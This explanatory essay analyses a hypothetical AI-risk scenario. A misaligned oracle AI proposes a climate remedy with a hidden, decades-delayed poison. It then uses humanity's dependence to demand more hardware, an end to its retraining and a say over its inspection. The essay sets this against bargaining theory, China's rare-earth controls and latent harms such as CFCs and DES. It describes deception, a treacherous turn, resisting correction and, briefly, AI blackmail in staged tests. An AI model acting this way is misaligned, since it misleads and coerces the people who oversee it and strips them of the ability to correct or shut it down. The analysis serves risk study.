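# AI-proposed technologies with delayed harms, and the dependence they could create

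## What is the scenario, and where does it come from?

One scenario in the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI) begins with an AI offering people a technology that meets a pressing need, such as a remedy for global warming. The technology looks harmless, and people adopt it everywhere. Years later it turns out to have side effects that only the AI can manage, and humanity has to negotiate with, or obey, a system it can no longer safely switch off.

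The scenario combines delayed harm with dependence. A delayed harm is damage that becomes visible only long after the technology causing it has come into wide use. People depend on a system when they could not bear the consequences of doing without it. Many ordinary technologies have brought one or the other. The scenario adds a supplier with aims of its own, which may have foreseen the harm and can set terms for containing it.

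### The scenario step by step

The steps are easier to follow with a made-up remedy, such as an engineered strain of plankton that absorbs carbon dioxide as it grows and carries the carbon to the sea floor when it dies.

1. The request. Governments that have failed to stop global warming put the problem to an AI far better at science than any person. Friedman (2026), a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, imagines such a moment in a column for Project Syndicate: it is 2035, warming is about to pass the limit of 1.5 °C, and people ask a superintelligent "Oracle" for a fix. The word also has a technical sense. An oracle AI is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define it.

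2. The harmless-looking answer. The AI replies with the design of the plankton. Tank tests and several seasons of sea trials turn up no damage. But this is a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, and its answer leaves something out. On the sea floor the dead plankton give off a compound that poisons fish, and deep currents will take thirty years to carry it back to the surface.

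3. Adoption. Ships seed every ocean and the temperature stops rising. Governments drop slower and dearer climate measures, and the people who knew how to run them retire or move to other work.

4. The silent interval. For three decades nobody measures anything amiss in the waters where people fish. The AI answers other questions, and answers them well, so trust in it grows.

5. The discovery of harm. Fish begin to die where deep water wells up, and researchers trace the poison to the plankton. Ending the programme that day would bring little relief, since thirty years' worth of the compound is already on its way up.

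6. The offer. The AI can design a microbe that breaks the compound down. The compound varies from sea to sea and from year to year, so each season needs a new microbe, and no human team can work out the next one. Without the AI the fisheries fail and many people go hungry.

7. The new terms. Some seasons later the AI attaches conditions to its help. It asks for more computing hardware, then for an end to retraining, then for a say in who may inspect it. Each demand looks small beside a famine.

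An oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, could do all of this. In the story, people breed the plankton, load the ships and pay for the fuel. The AI gives them one incomplete answer and, decades later, can give or withhold further answers.

The usual explanation for why an AI would want such a position is that it has instrumental goals, which are goals pursued because they help with something else, as people pursue money. The standard examples for an AI are energy, computing power and its own continued operation, since these help with nearly any final aim, including the odd aims that misalignment can produce. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) repeats a stock illustration in which an AI trained to maximise the number of smiling humans finds that filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans satisfies its instructions even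 better. Such an AI need not dislike anyone, but people would try to stop it. If they depended on it too much to stop it, it would be free to carry on, so becoming indispensable is an instrumental goal in the plankton story.

The change in the AI's conduct between the fourth step and the seventh is known as a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues other aims once it is strong enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the idea is now standard in lists of AI risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review that merges many such lists into one database, includes a misaligned system that uses clues about whether anyone is monitoring it to appear aligned, and hides its real objectives until it is "sufficiently empowered". In most versions, the AI gains power by getting smarter or controlling more machines. In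 this scenario, its power grows because people reorganise their world around its invention, even if its capabilities have not changed since the request.

The story leaves open when the AI learned of the harm. It may have designed the technology to produce the poison, foreseen the poison as a by-product and kept quiet, or been as surprised as everyone else and then taken advantage of the situation. The planned version would require an AI that can predict conditions in an ocean thirty years ahead and is willing to wait that long. The opportunistic version would require only that the AI have aims of its own by the time people come to it for help.

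### What the printed versions contain

The closest thing to a source is a single sentence in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013), by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, is still dangerous. He writes that it can trick people with "brilliant technology with undetectable 'poison pills'", or become so important to the economy or to society that "we dare not turn it off, whatever it does".

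That sentence contains both halves of the scenario but joins them with "or". In the first half, the technology carries a hidden harm. Armstrong does not specify what kind of harm, how long it stays hidden, or whether anyone could treat it afterwards. In the second half, people depend on the AI because it is useful, and no harm has to occur. His abstract also lists traps and "simply becoming dependent" as separate weaknesses. In the plankton story, the harm creates the dependence, because the poison pill is why people dare not turn the AI off. Armstrong does not make that causal link. He also gives no argument for the word "undetectable", which he asserts in passing.

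Kovarik and his co-authors do describe an AI gaining influence through a harmful side effect of its climate advice. They imagine a robot that people know to be power-seeking and keep under restrictions, but still consult on hard questions such as how to cure cancer or solve global warming. Its advice on global warming raises tension around the world as a side effect, and the robot uses that tension to become "indispensable, trusted, and eventually released".

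The example still matches the scenario only partly. The harm is political, with nations growing more hostile to one another, and nothing goes wrong with the remedy itself. The trouble also follows the advice without a long delay. People come to need the robot, but the example does not say what it does for them or whether it ever sets terms. The example takes up only a few lines, in a set of illustrations that Kovarik and colleagues say readers can safely skip, and they take no position on whether the illustrations are true. Their main subject is whether any formal model could test the claim that nearly every goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction. The robot example illustrates one step of that argument but is not evidence that the step would work.

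Other texts contain smaller parts of the scenario. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than its masters and devises "helpful advice" that also happens to serve its own freedom. Advice that works as promised but also benefits the adviser is the core of the scenario's second step. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a survey of how present training methods could produce misaligned systems, raises the possibility that advanced AIs convince people it is safe to deploy them widely, then use the positions they have gained to disempower humans. This includes the adoption and the later turn against humans, but people adopt the AI itself rather than a technology it invented. A novel-like chapter in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate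 Soares, also comes close. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, an AI secretly causes a disease, and copies of it then help to produce the cures.

A search found no earlier or fuller text that combines a climate remedy, a delay of many years and a weakened human bargaining position, so the full scenario is a composite. The poisoned gift and the fear of switching off come from Armstrong, and the climate setting and the causal link come from Kovarik and colleagues. The long delay and the negotiation at the end are additions. This affects how far the scenario can be relied on, because neither Armstrong nor Kovarik and colleagues have defended the whole argument, and critics have had no full statement of it to attack. Each step therefore has to be assessed separately.

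### The same damage by accident

A better-known story about an AI and the sea looks similar but works quite differently. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell imagines people asking a future AI to reverse the ocean acidification caused by rising carbon dioxide. The AI develops a catalyst that sets off a very fast chemical reaction between ocean and atmosphere, and the oceans recover. But the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, and people slowly suffocate.

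Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, means this as a story about badly stated objectives. The people in it ask for less acidic water but don't specify that the air must stay breathable, and the machine does what they ask. It has no reason to hide the loss of oxygen, because oxygen plays no part in its objective. It also gains nothing from the disaster, since it has no cure to sell, sets no terms, and would soon have no one left to bargain with.

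The two stories also call for different precautions. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that the trouble with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine optimises a fixed objective, is the difficulty of specifying objectives "completely and correctly". He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Such an AI would have reason to ask about the oxygen before it released the catalyst. The AI in the plankton story already knows that people want living fish. In the planned version, that is why the poison is worth hiding, and giving the AI a longer list of human wishes would only help it learn more about what people would pay to protect.

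Outsiders could find it very hard to tell a planted flaw from an honest mistake. Thirty years later, investigators would find dying fish and a flawed design in either case. The AI's offer of help would not settle the question, because a well-meaning AI would make the same offer. The first real clue might be the conditions the AI attached to its help, and by then people would already need it.

### What would have to be true

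For the scenario to happen as told, four claims must all be true: the harm can stay hidden, checking fails, the AI has a motive, and dependence gives it leverage. Someone who gave each claim an even chance, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole scenario a one in sixteen chance. The second and fourth claims tend to be true together, because an AI far enough ahead of human science to get a flaw past every reviewer is also more likely to be the only one able to manage that flaw later.

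Harm that would create this dependence is harder to find than it sounds, because it has to be both late and large. If the harm appears after two years, most of the world has not yet adopted the technology and can still decline it. A minor harm that appears after thirty years creates no dependence on the AI, because people can live with it. The plankton story meets both conditions by assuming a slow ocean current that delays the damage. How often, if ever, real technologies cause serious harm after such a delay is a question more for history and the natural sciences than for the theory of AI.

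People will examine a planetary remedy before they use it, probably with the help of other AI systems. The claim about checking assumes that all of these examiners miss something the first AI knows or could work out. The first AI must also keep this advantage until the harm appears. If human science or a rival AI catches up before then, somebody else can design the microbe when the fish start dying, and the first AI has no monopoly.

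The argument from instrumental goals gives a general reason to expect misaligned systems to seek influence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that people would probably use whatever power they hold to disable or correct a misaligned AI, so such an AI has an incentive to reduce that power. This explains why an AI might want people to depend on it, but not why it would choose a method that takes thirty years. Much of the danger can remain even without this motive. In a story from *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, governments come to rely on negotiation software although nobody meant them to.

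In the last step of the scenario, the AI gains leverage over people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) names two cruder ways an AI could try to get it, hacking into critical systems and stealing sensitive information. Offering people a useful technology has advantages over both, because it breaks no law, sets off no alarm, and people install it themselves at their own expense. But needing something from a supplier does not by itself give the supplier power over you. A hospital needs electricity constantly, yet the power company does not choose its surgeons, because the company needs customers and answers to courts and regulators. For dependence to become power over people, the AI must be the only source of the help, be able to withhold it, and have less to lose than they do if the two sides fail to agree.

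## How does dependence change what each side can demand?

A supplier that people cannot do without may still have to accept modest terms, because it also loses something if the talks fail. Economists have a standard way of working out how each side's potential loss shapes a deal, which goes back to John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash considered two parties who could both gain by cooperating but first had to agree on how to share the gain.

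### The fallback and the split

Nash's theory starts from the fallback, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. He uses a number, called utility, to measure how much each party values an outcome, and sets it at zero for no agreement. He then lists conditions that a sensible bargain should meet. The parties should never settle on one outcome when another would leave both better off. If their situations are mirror images, they should gain equally. If they would pick a bargain from a long list, they should also pick it from a shorter version of the list that still includes it. The units of utility must not matter, since doubling all of one party's numbers doesn't change its preferences. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains.

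Nash's own example is a swap between two men, Bill and Jack, who have no money. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Jack also gave Bill his hat, the gains would be 14 and 3, and the product would drop to 42. If Jack instead kept the knife, the gains would be 6 and 7, and the product would again be 42.

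The rule becomes much simpler when the parties can pay each other in something both of them value, such as money. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each party makes the same profit. In other words, each side gets its fallback plus half of whatever the agreement adds. If cooperation is worth *T* in total, people's fallback is *p* and the AI's is *a*, then:

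- people get *p* + (*T* − *p* − *a*)/2
- the AI gets *a* + (*T* − *p* − *a*)/2

The following invented numbers illustrate the formula using the plankton story. Cooperation between people and the AI is worth 100. Before adoption, people could use slower and more expensive climate measures without the AI, which would give them 60. An AI that people have switched off gets 0. Once the fish begin to die, people without the AI get only 10. In the last row, the AI can also run without human help, which is worth 30 to it.

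| Situation | People alone | AI alone | Gain from agreeing | People get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| After the harm appears | 10 | 0 | 90 | 55 | 45 |
| After the harm appears, AI can run alone | 10 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

The AI's share more than doubles between the first row and the second, although the AI is no more capable than before. Each point that people lose from their fallback moves half a point from their share to the AI's. The plankton's poison lowers people's fallback, and a remedy that is dangerous to stop would too. For example, suddenly ending solar geoengineering could cause a termination shock.

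The table keeps the total at 100, even though dying fish make everyone poorer. If the total falls to 70, people get 40 and the AI gets 30, which is still more than the 20 it had before adoption. The AI gains as long as the total stays above 50, so an AI that planted the flaw could destroy almost half the value of cooperating and still benefit.

Nash assumes that both parties are highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about what the other wants. The AI in the scenario would probably know far more about people's wishes than they knew about its own, and it might be the better negotiator. If it won three quarters of the gain in the second row by bargaining better, people would get 32.5 and the AI 67.5. The half-and-half division is therefore a cautious estimate of the AI's share.

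Nash also assumes that neither party can affect the other without the other's consent. An AI that only declines to help roughly fits this assumption, because people then stay at their fallback of 10, but an AI that could release more poison would violate it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where threats play a role.

### Hold-up, and why an early promise may not last

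People's fallback drops from 60 to 10 partly because they seeded every ocean and let the alternatives lapse. Economists call it hold-up when one party gets better terms by exploiting a commitment the other has already made and can't recover. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) explain it with a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*.

A printer installs a press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. That just covers the printer's daily costs of $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. Once the press is in place, the best offer from anyone else nearby is $3,500. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and cut the price almost to $3,500, and the printer is still better off accepting. So $2,000 a day is open to hold-up. Without a second customer, the printer could only move the press elsewhere and earn $1,000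 a day after running costs, so the publisher could push the price down to about $2,500.

The printer can also exploit the publisher's dependence. A publisher that can't find another press at short notice can lose a lot from even a brief stoppage, so the printer can claim breakdowns and ask for more money. Klein and his co-authors use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses. Book publishers generally don't, because a book can wait a few weeks for another printer. In the plankton story, a microbe for this season's poison is much more like a newspaper than a book, because it can't wait long for another supplier.

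Competition before the deal gives no protection afterwards. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), describes how a contest among many bidders turns into a relationship between very few parties once someone has invested in assets that are worth much less in any other use. Governments might have compared proposals from a dozen AI systems before choosing the plankton, but thirty years later, with the plankton in every ocean, the other eleven proposals are of little use to them.

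Before adopting an AI's technology, people could make the AI promise to support it on fixed terms, but the contract may not cover problems they failed to imagine. Williamson argues that all complex contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. The gap in the contract is worse than usual in the planned version of the scenario, because the AI foresees the problem and doesn't disclose it.

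Even a promise that covered the poison would need some means of enforcement. Klein and colleagues identify two things that can hold a party to a long-term contract, a court and the prospect of losing future business. Courts work on parties that have something to lose. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) asks why textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. He explains that a company nobody could sue could not borrow money or sign a contract, because nobody would have reason to believe its promises. An AI that owns nothing is in much the same position, however sincere it may be when it makes the promise. The prospect of losing business restrains the AI only until customers adopt its technology, because afterwards they have no alternative.

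Enforcement also takes time. Klein and colleagues point out that a printer's threat to pull out the press is credible even when it is illegal and a judge might forbid it, because a newspaper loses money every day it isn't published.

Klein and colleagues' main remedy for hold-up is ownership, because a publisher that owns its press does not have to rent one from someone who could raise the price. But they add that if only one employee knows how to maintain a machine, that employee can still cheat the machine's owner, because the owner has not acquired the knowledge. This qualification fits the AI better than it fits a printer. People, or at least some company, would presumably own the computers the AI runs on, but ownership would protect people only if they could also get the AI to use what it knows on their behalf. They could do that with an aligned AI, but if the AI were misaligned, they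 might own every chip and still not get the microbe.

The theory also gives a reason to doubt the scenario, because firms that fear hold-up prepare for it by keeping standby equipment, holding larger stocks and avoiding investments that tie them to one partner. Governments might do the same with any planetary technology, even if they didn't suspect a hidden harm. In the numbers above, a standby programme that kept people's fallback at 40 after the harm appeared would limit the AI's share to 30.

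### Why refusing is easier than attacking

Schelling's essay discusses threats that would hurt both sides. A driver who threatens to ram a car that won't give way doesn't want to do it, even after the other driver refuses. Such a threat works only if the person making it commits himself to carrying it out, or appears to. Blackmail, which AI models have attempted in staged experiments, has the same weakness, because the blackmailer usually gains nothing by publishing the secret after the victim refuses.

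The AI in the plankton story could pressure governments without attacking anyone, just by declining to design the next microbe. Schelling notes that landlords find it easier to remove a tenant by shutting off the utilities than by threatening forcible eviction. The pressure starts small and grows by itself, and the tenant can end it at any time by moving out. Blame then tends to fall on whoever holds out. Governments would face similar pressure if fish stocks shrank a little each month.

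The size of each demand also matters. Schelling observes that a party can get away with a series of small steps if the other side can retaliate only with one large act that would also hurt itself. The AI likewise makes its demands one at a time. People's best-known response is to switch it off, but then they would lose the fisheries. No single demand is bad enough to justify that loss, so they grant each one, although they would never have agreed to all of them at the start.

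If the AI declines to help and no agreement follows, though, it gives up 45 in the second row of the table, and people can try to wait it out. A threat that is easy to carry out is more believable, but it can still fail if the other side can hold out longer.

People can also bind themselves. Schelling argues that a negotiator who visibly cannot give way is often in a stronger position than one who can. His example is American officials negotiating under a law that Congress has no time to change. A law that forbade governments to give up inspection rights in exchange for repairs might protect people in this way. It would have to be in place before the AI made its demand, and the AI would have to believe that it would last. The AI would be unlikely to believe this if parliament could quickly repeal the law during a food shortage.

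### China's rare-earth controls

A recent trade dispute shows how this kind of leverage works between human parties. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong permanent magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines and weapons. According to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024. It also made 94% of the sintered permanent magnets, up from around half in 2005.

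In April 2025 China imposed export controls on seven of the heavier rare earths, including compounds and magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply in April and May. Some carmakers cut production and a few plants closed temporarily, until China granted licences and shipments recovered. In October China announced much wider controls. These added five more elements, processing equipment and technology, and required licences even for goods made in other countries if they contained Chinese rare earths. The IEA estimated that the full set of controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

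Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, by IEA figures, and tripling their price would add about 0.1% to the cost of the car. China's leverage therefore came from what buyers would lose if they had to do without rare earths, and had little to do with what they normally paid for them.

The October controls never took full effect. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, China suspended them for a year. The United States in turn suspended its new "Affiliates Rule", which had extended American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already subject to them. Kharon, a research company, reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described this as a direct exchange for the rare-earth suspension. The United States also halved a 20% tariff linked to the fentanyl trade as part of the same agreement, according to *United States and China Reach Trade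 Agreement*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Most of what the two governments gave up was only weeks old. The United States had announced its rule at the end of September, and China had answered with its controls on 9 October. China's older controls were harder to remove. China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* records the White House's statement that China had agreed to their "de facto removal". But exporters still needed a licence for each shipment of the seven elements in December 2026, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). When the one-year suspension of the October controls ran out in November 2026, China extended it by only two months while the two countries continued negotiating, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*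 (2026).

Buyers have been slow to find substitutes. Japan had an early warning from the export controls of 2010, and its industry has since cut its total demand for rare earths by 30%, but it still had trouble when China tightened controls on exports to Japan in January 2026. In the first half of that year, its imports of dysprosium raw material, which helps magnets withstand heat, fell by 82% to 13 tons. Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) reports these figures and a Japanese newspaper's finding that the country had yet to build a stable alternative supply. Global Times is a Chinese state paper with an interest in that conclusion, but the figures come from Japan's finance ministry.

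Other countries are at an earlier stage. The IEA estimates that existing plants outside China, with their planned expansions, would cover about a quarter of the refining those countries will need in 2035 and well under a fifth of the magnets. It estimates that closing the gap would cost around $60 billion over a decade, which is small compared with $6.5 trillion a year. Money is only part of the difficulty. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for a key step in making high-performance magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. By spring 2026, buyers in Europe were paying about five times the Chinese price for dysprosium and terbium.

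So the supplier could act within weeks, while its customers needed a decade or more to improve their fallback. This supports the bargaining half of the scenario. Nothing in the case resembles the hidden flaw, since the dependence grew openly, because Chinese supplies were cheap. China had around nine tenths of the world's refining but could not dictate American policy. It won a limited and temporary concession from the United States, which could also withhold things Chinese companies wanted.

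### When the AI's position is weaker

An AI needs electricity and chips, and people supply both. The second row of the table already accounts for this by assuming that an AI gets nothing once people switch it off, and the AI still gets 45. Control of the power supply therefore limits what the AI can demand but leaves it with some bargaining power. People would do better if they could punish it in small steps, such as taking a tenth of its hardware offline for each week it refuses, so that they could respond without shutting it down completely. They would also have to act together, because a government that offered the AI a protected data centre in return for clean water along its own coast would improve the AI's fallback and leave everyone else worse off.

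People lose this source of strength if the AI learns to run its own power stations and chip factories, as in the third row. Requests for hardware are therefore more serious than they look, because hardware, unlike money, may also improve the AI's fallback for the next negotiation. In the example, raising that fallback from 0 to 30 moves another 15 points from people to the AI.

Rival AIs could do more for people than any control over electricity. In the printing example, the second customer's offer of $3,500 sets a minimum price, and a rival able to supply the microbe would similarly set a minimum for people. Suppose the rival's repair would leave people with 70 after its fee. Their fallback would then be 70 instead of 10, and they would get 85 to the first AI's 15, which is better than the terms they had before adoption. A rival might also arrive much sooner than a new rare-earth industry,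 because it would need a design rather than mines and refineries, and it could study every microbe the first AI had already released.

For this to work, the rival must be able to finish before the fisheries collapse, and people must be able to tell whether its microbe is safe. The rival must also be independent of the first AI. A copy of the first AI, or a system trained in nearly the same way, might share its aims and refuse for the same reasons. Two AIs that agreed to hold out for the same terms would bargain as one. The first AI may also know something about the compound that nobody can learn from samples, in which case the rival would start far behind.

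An AI that needs a working economy could still make a believable threat to withhold part of its help. People might reasonably doubt that it would let a famine happen, since a famine could bring down the governments and companies that keep its computers running. That doubt is justified if the AI can choose only between full help and complete ruin. But Schelling points out that someone making a threat may fear the other side's collapse without minding its discomfort. In his example, nobody believes a donor who threatens to end foreign aid altogether, but a threat to make a small cut for each small misuse of funds is believable. Since the compound in the plankton story varies from sea to sea, the AI could treat most of the ocean and leave one region's waters untreated for a season.

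People might also misjudge what the AI is willing to lose. Schelling describes a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. Schelling writes that the man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Governments that did not understand an AI's aims would have trouble ruling out that it would accept its own destruction, and they might give in to its demands to avoid finding out.

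## How can a technology's harm stay hidden for decades?

The AI's bargaining power in the plankton story comes from a poison that nobody notices for thirty years. Several real products have also looked safe, spread around the world and turned out decades later to be doing serious damage. Harm can stay hidden because it takes longer to appear than any test lasts, because it builds up slowly towards a threshold, or because it is too small to measure until much of the world uses the product.

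### Latency, accumulation and scale

Latency is the time between exposure to something and the first visible harm. Suppose a drug makes one user in a hundred ill, always exactly twenty years after the first dose, and its maker tests it for five years. If 10,000 people take part, 100 of them will eventually fall ill, but none during the trial. If a million take part, 10,000 will fall ill, and again none during the trial. The number of cases a trial can find is

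subjects × share eventually harmed × share of that harm that appears before the trial ends

When the last factor is zero, the result is zero however many subjects there are.

Real latencies vary from person to person, so a few cases may come early. The table assumes that latencies follow a bell curve with an average of twenty years, and that about two thirds of cases appear between years 15 and 25. One subject in a hundred still falls ill eventually.

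| Years of follow-up | Expected cases among 10,000 subjects | Expected cases among 1 million subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 10 | 2 | 230 |
| 15 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 50 | 5,000 |

In a five-year trial with a million subjects, the drug would cause 14 cases, but researchers would probably not recognise them. If one person in 10,000 gets the same illness each year for other reasons, a million people will have about 500 cases in five years without the drug. Chance typically moves that number by about 22 in either direction.

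The maker could keep following its trial subjects after the drug goes on sale. If the illness always appears 20 years after the first dose, and the trial starts in year 0 and sales in year 5, the first subjects fall ill in year 20. Even if the maker withdraws the drug that day, the public will have been taking it for 15 years, and people who started just before the withdrawal will fall ill in year 40. The follow-up still gives five years' warning before the first ordinary users fall ill, and the withdrawal protects everyone who would have started later.

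Harm can also stay hidden when it depends on the total amount that has built up. Suppose a chemical never breaks down and has no effect on the fish in a lake until the lake holds 1,000 tonnes of it. A factory that releases 10 tonnes a year can run for almost a century without visible damage. If releases have instead long been doubling every ten years, the lake holds only half the fatal amount ten years before the fish die, and a quarter twenty years before.

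If the chemical does break down, the amount in the lake levels off at the yearly release multiplied by the chemical's average lifetime. With a release of 10 tonnes a year and an average lifetime of 50 years, that is 500 tonnes. After a five-year trial, the lake would hold about 48 tonnes, less than a tenth of the eventual amount. If the factory closed, the lake would take about 35 years to lose half of what it held.

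A harm that is already happening can go unnoticed while a technology is used on a small scale. It may be too rare to show up. If 3,000 people try a product and none is harmed, the result gives 95% confidence only that the true rate of harm is below about one in 1,000, which would still allow a million injuries among a billion users. The harm may also be spread too thinly to measure. If worldwide use of a gas would thin the ozone layer by 5%, a test region with a thousandth of that use would thin it by about 0.005%, too little for any instrument to distinguish from the effects of weather. Comparing the test region with the rest of the world wouldn't help, because they share the same air.

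### Chlorofluorocarbons

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could burn or poison people when they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, and his colleagues found a replacement that did neither, one of a family of compounds called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Midgley demonstrated its safety to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon, which had 15% of the refrigerant market by 1938, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. CFCs also made good propellants for spray cans, and by 1968 people were buying 2.3 billion such cans a year.

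Midgley's demonstration addressed the danger people knew about, a refrigerant leak in the kitchen. CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them, so they last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light.

The British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the open air in 1971. He wrote two years later that they posed "no conceivable hazard", a judgement that Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ5. A Mystery Solved* records him as later finding completely wrong. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, explained in the journal *Nature* what the hazard was. Above about 20 kilometres, ultraviolet light splits CFC molecules and frees chlorine atoms, which then react with ozone (O₃) in two steps:

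- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a large amount of ozone.

Molina and Rowland calculated that the two main CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. At the time, the air held about five years' worth of production. By the rule used for the lake, constant emissions of a gas that lasts 50 years would build up to ten times that amount, and of one that lasts 150 years, to thirty times. But emissions were growing. American output of these chemicals had grown by 8.7% a year in the decade to 1971, doubling about every eight years. Molina and Rowland also warned that if anyone measured a loss of ozone, it would keep getting worse for some time, because gas released earlier would still be on its way up.

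They worked this out from laboratory measurements and a model of how air mixes, before anyone had observed any damage. Governments restricted only some uses of CFCs. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but cut back the search around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors. Nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica. Molina and Rowland had expected a gradual loss, and had noted that they knew essentially nothing about reactions on particle surfaces, which turned out to cause the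 hole. Chlorine and bromine destroy Antarctic ozone with the help of cloud particles that form in very cold air, as the American weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2026), explains.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and every country eventually ratified it. The first version only required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, but later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out. By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

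The ozone layer is recovering slowly. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the United Nations' weather agency, WMO, reports that by one measure, ozone-destroying chemicals above Antarctica have declined by about a third since 2000. According to the 2022 international assessment it cites, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Antarctic hole would therefore persist for nearly eighty years after the treaty and more than ninety after the warning.

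Even now, the trend is hard to see from one year to the next. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that keeps Antarctic air cold. The 2026 hole might have been as much as 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak, but someone who saw only those two years might conclude that the treaty had failed.

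The same natural variation helped to hide the start of the damage. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) estimate that if scientists had always had today's satellites, they could have detected human-caused ozone loss in the late 1950s, about thirty years before the hole was discovered. The earliest signal would have come from high above the tropics, where the loss was small but natural variation was even smaller. Carbon tetrachloride, rather than CFCs, was the main cause of this early loss. *Scientists find ozone depletion began decades before discovery of ozone hole* (MIT News) describes the chemical as a dry-cleaning and degreasing agent in use by the 1930s.

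The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride, that factories use as raw material for other products. Its negotiators expected only 0.5% to leak and this use to decline, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). That use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and typical leakage is now about 3.6%. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that leaks at this rate could delay the ozone layer's recovery between the tropics and the poles by about seven years.

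### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen that chemists in England first made in 1938. Doctors in the United States began giving it to pregnant women in the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, because they thought a shortage of hormones caused many miscarriages. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved this use in 1947. An estimated five to ten million Americans were exposed, including the mothers and their children.

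DES did get a proper trial, but only after doctors had begun prescribing it. William Dieckmann and colleagues at the University of Chicago gave DES to 840 pregnant women and a placebo to 806 others. They reported in 1953 that the drug did not prevent miscarriage, but many doctors kept prescribing it.

The trial could not have found the worst harm, which appeared in the next generation. Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at a Boston hospital treated several young women for a vaginal cancer that hardly ever occurs at that age. One patient's mother wondered whether the DES she had taken could be the cause. Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer then compared the mothers of eight patients with 32 other mothers, four for each patient, whose daughters had been born in the same hospital at about the same time. They reported in April 1971 that seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES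 early in pregnancy, and none of the other 32 had.

In each of seven groups of five mothers, only the patient's mother had taken DES. If the drug had been harmless, the chance that the one mother who took it would be the patient's was one in five for each group, or about one in 78,000 for all seven. In November 1971 the FDA told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women. French doctors continued until 1977.

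A study of 40 mothers found the harm that a trial of 1,646 women had missed, because by then the daughters had grown up. The cancer was also so rare that the Chicago researchers would probably have missed it even if they had waited. It strikes about one exposed daughter in 1,000, and their 840 treated women would have had about 420 daughters, so the expected number of cases was 0.4.

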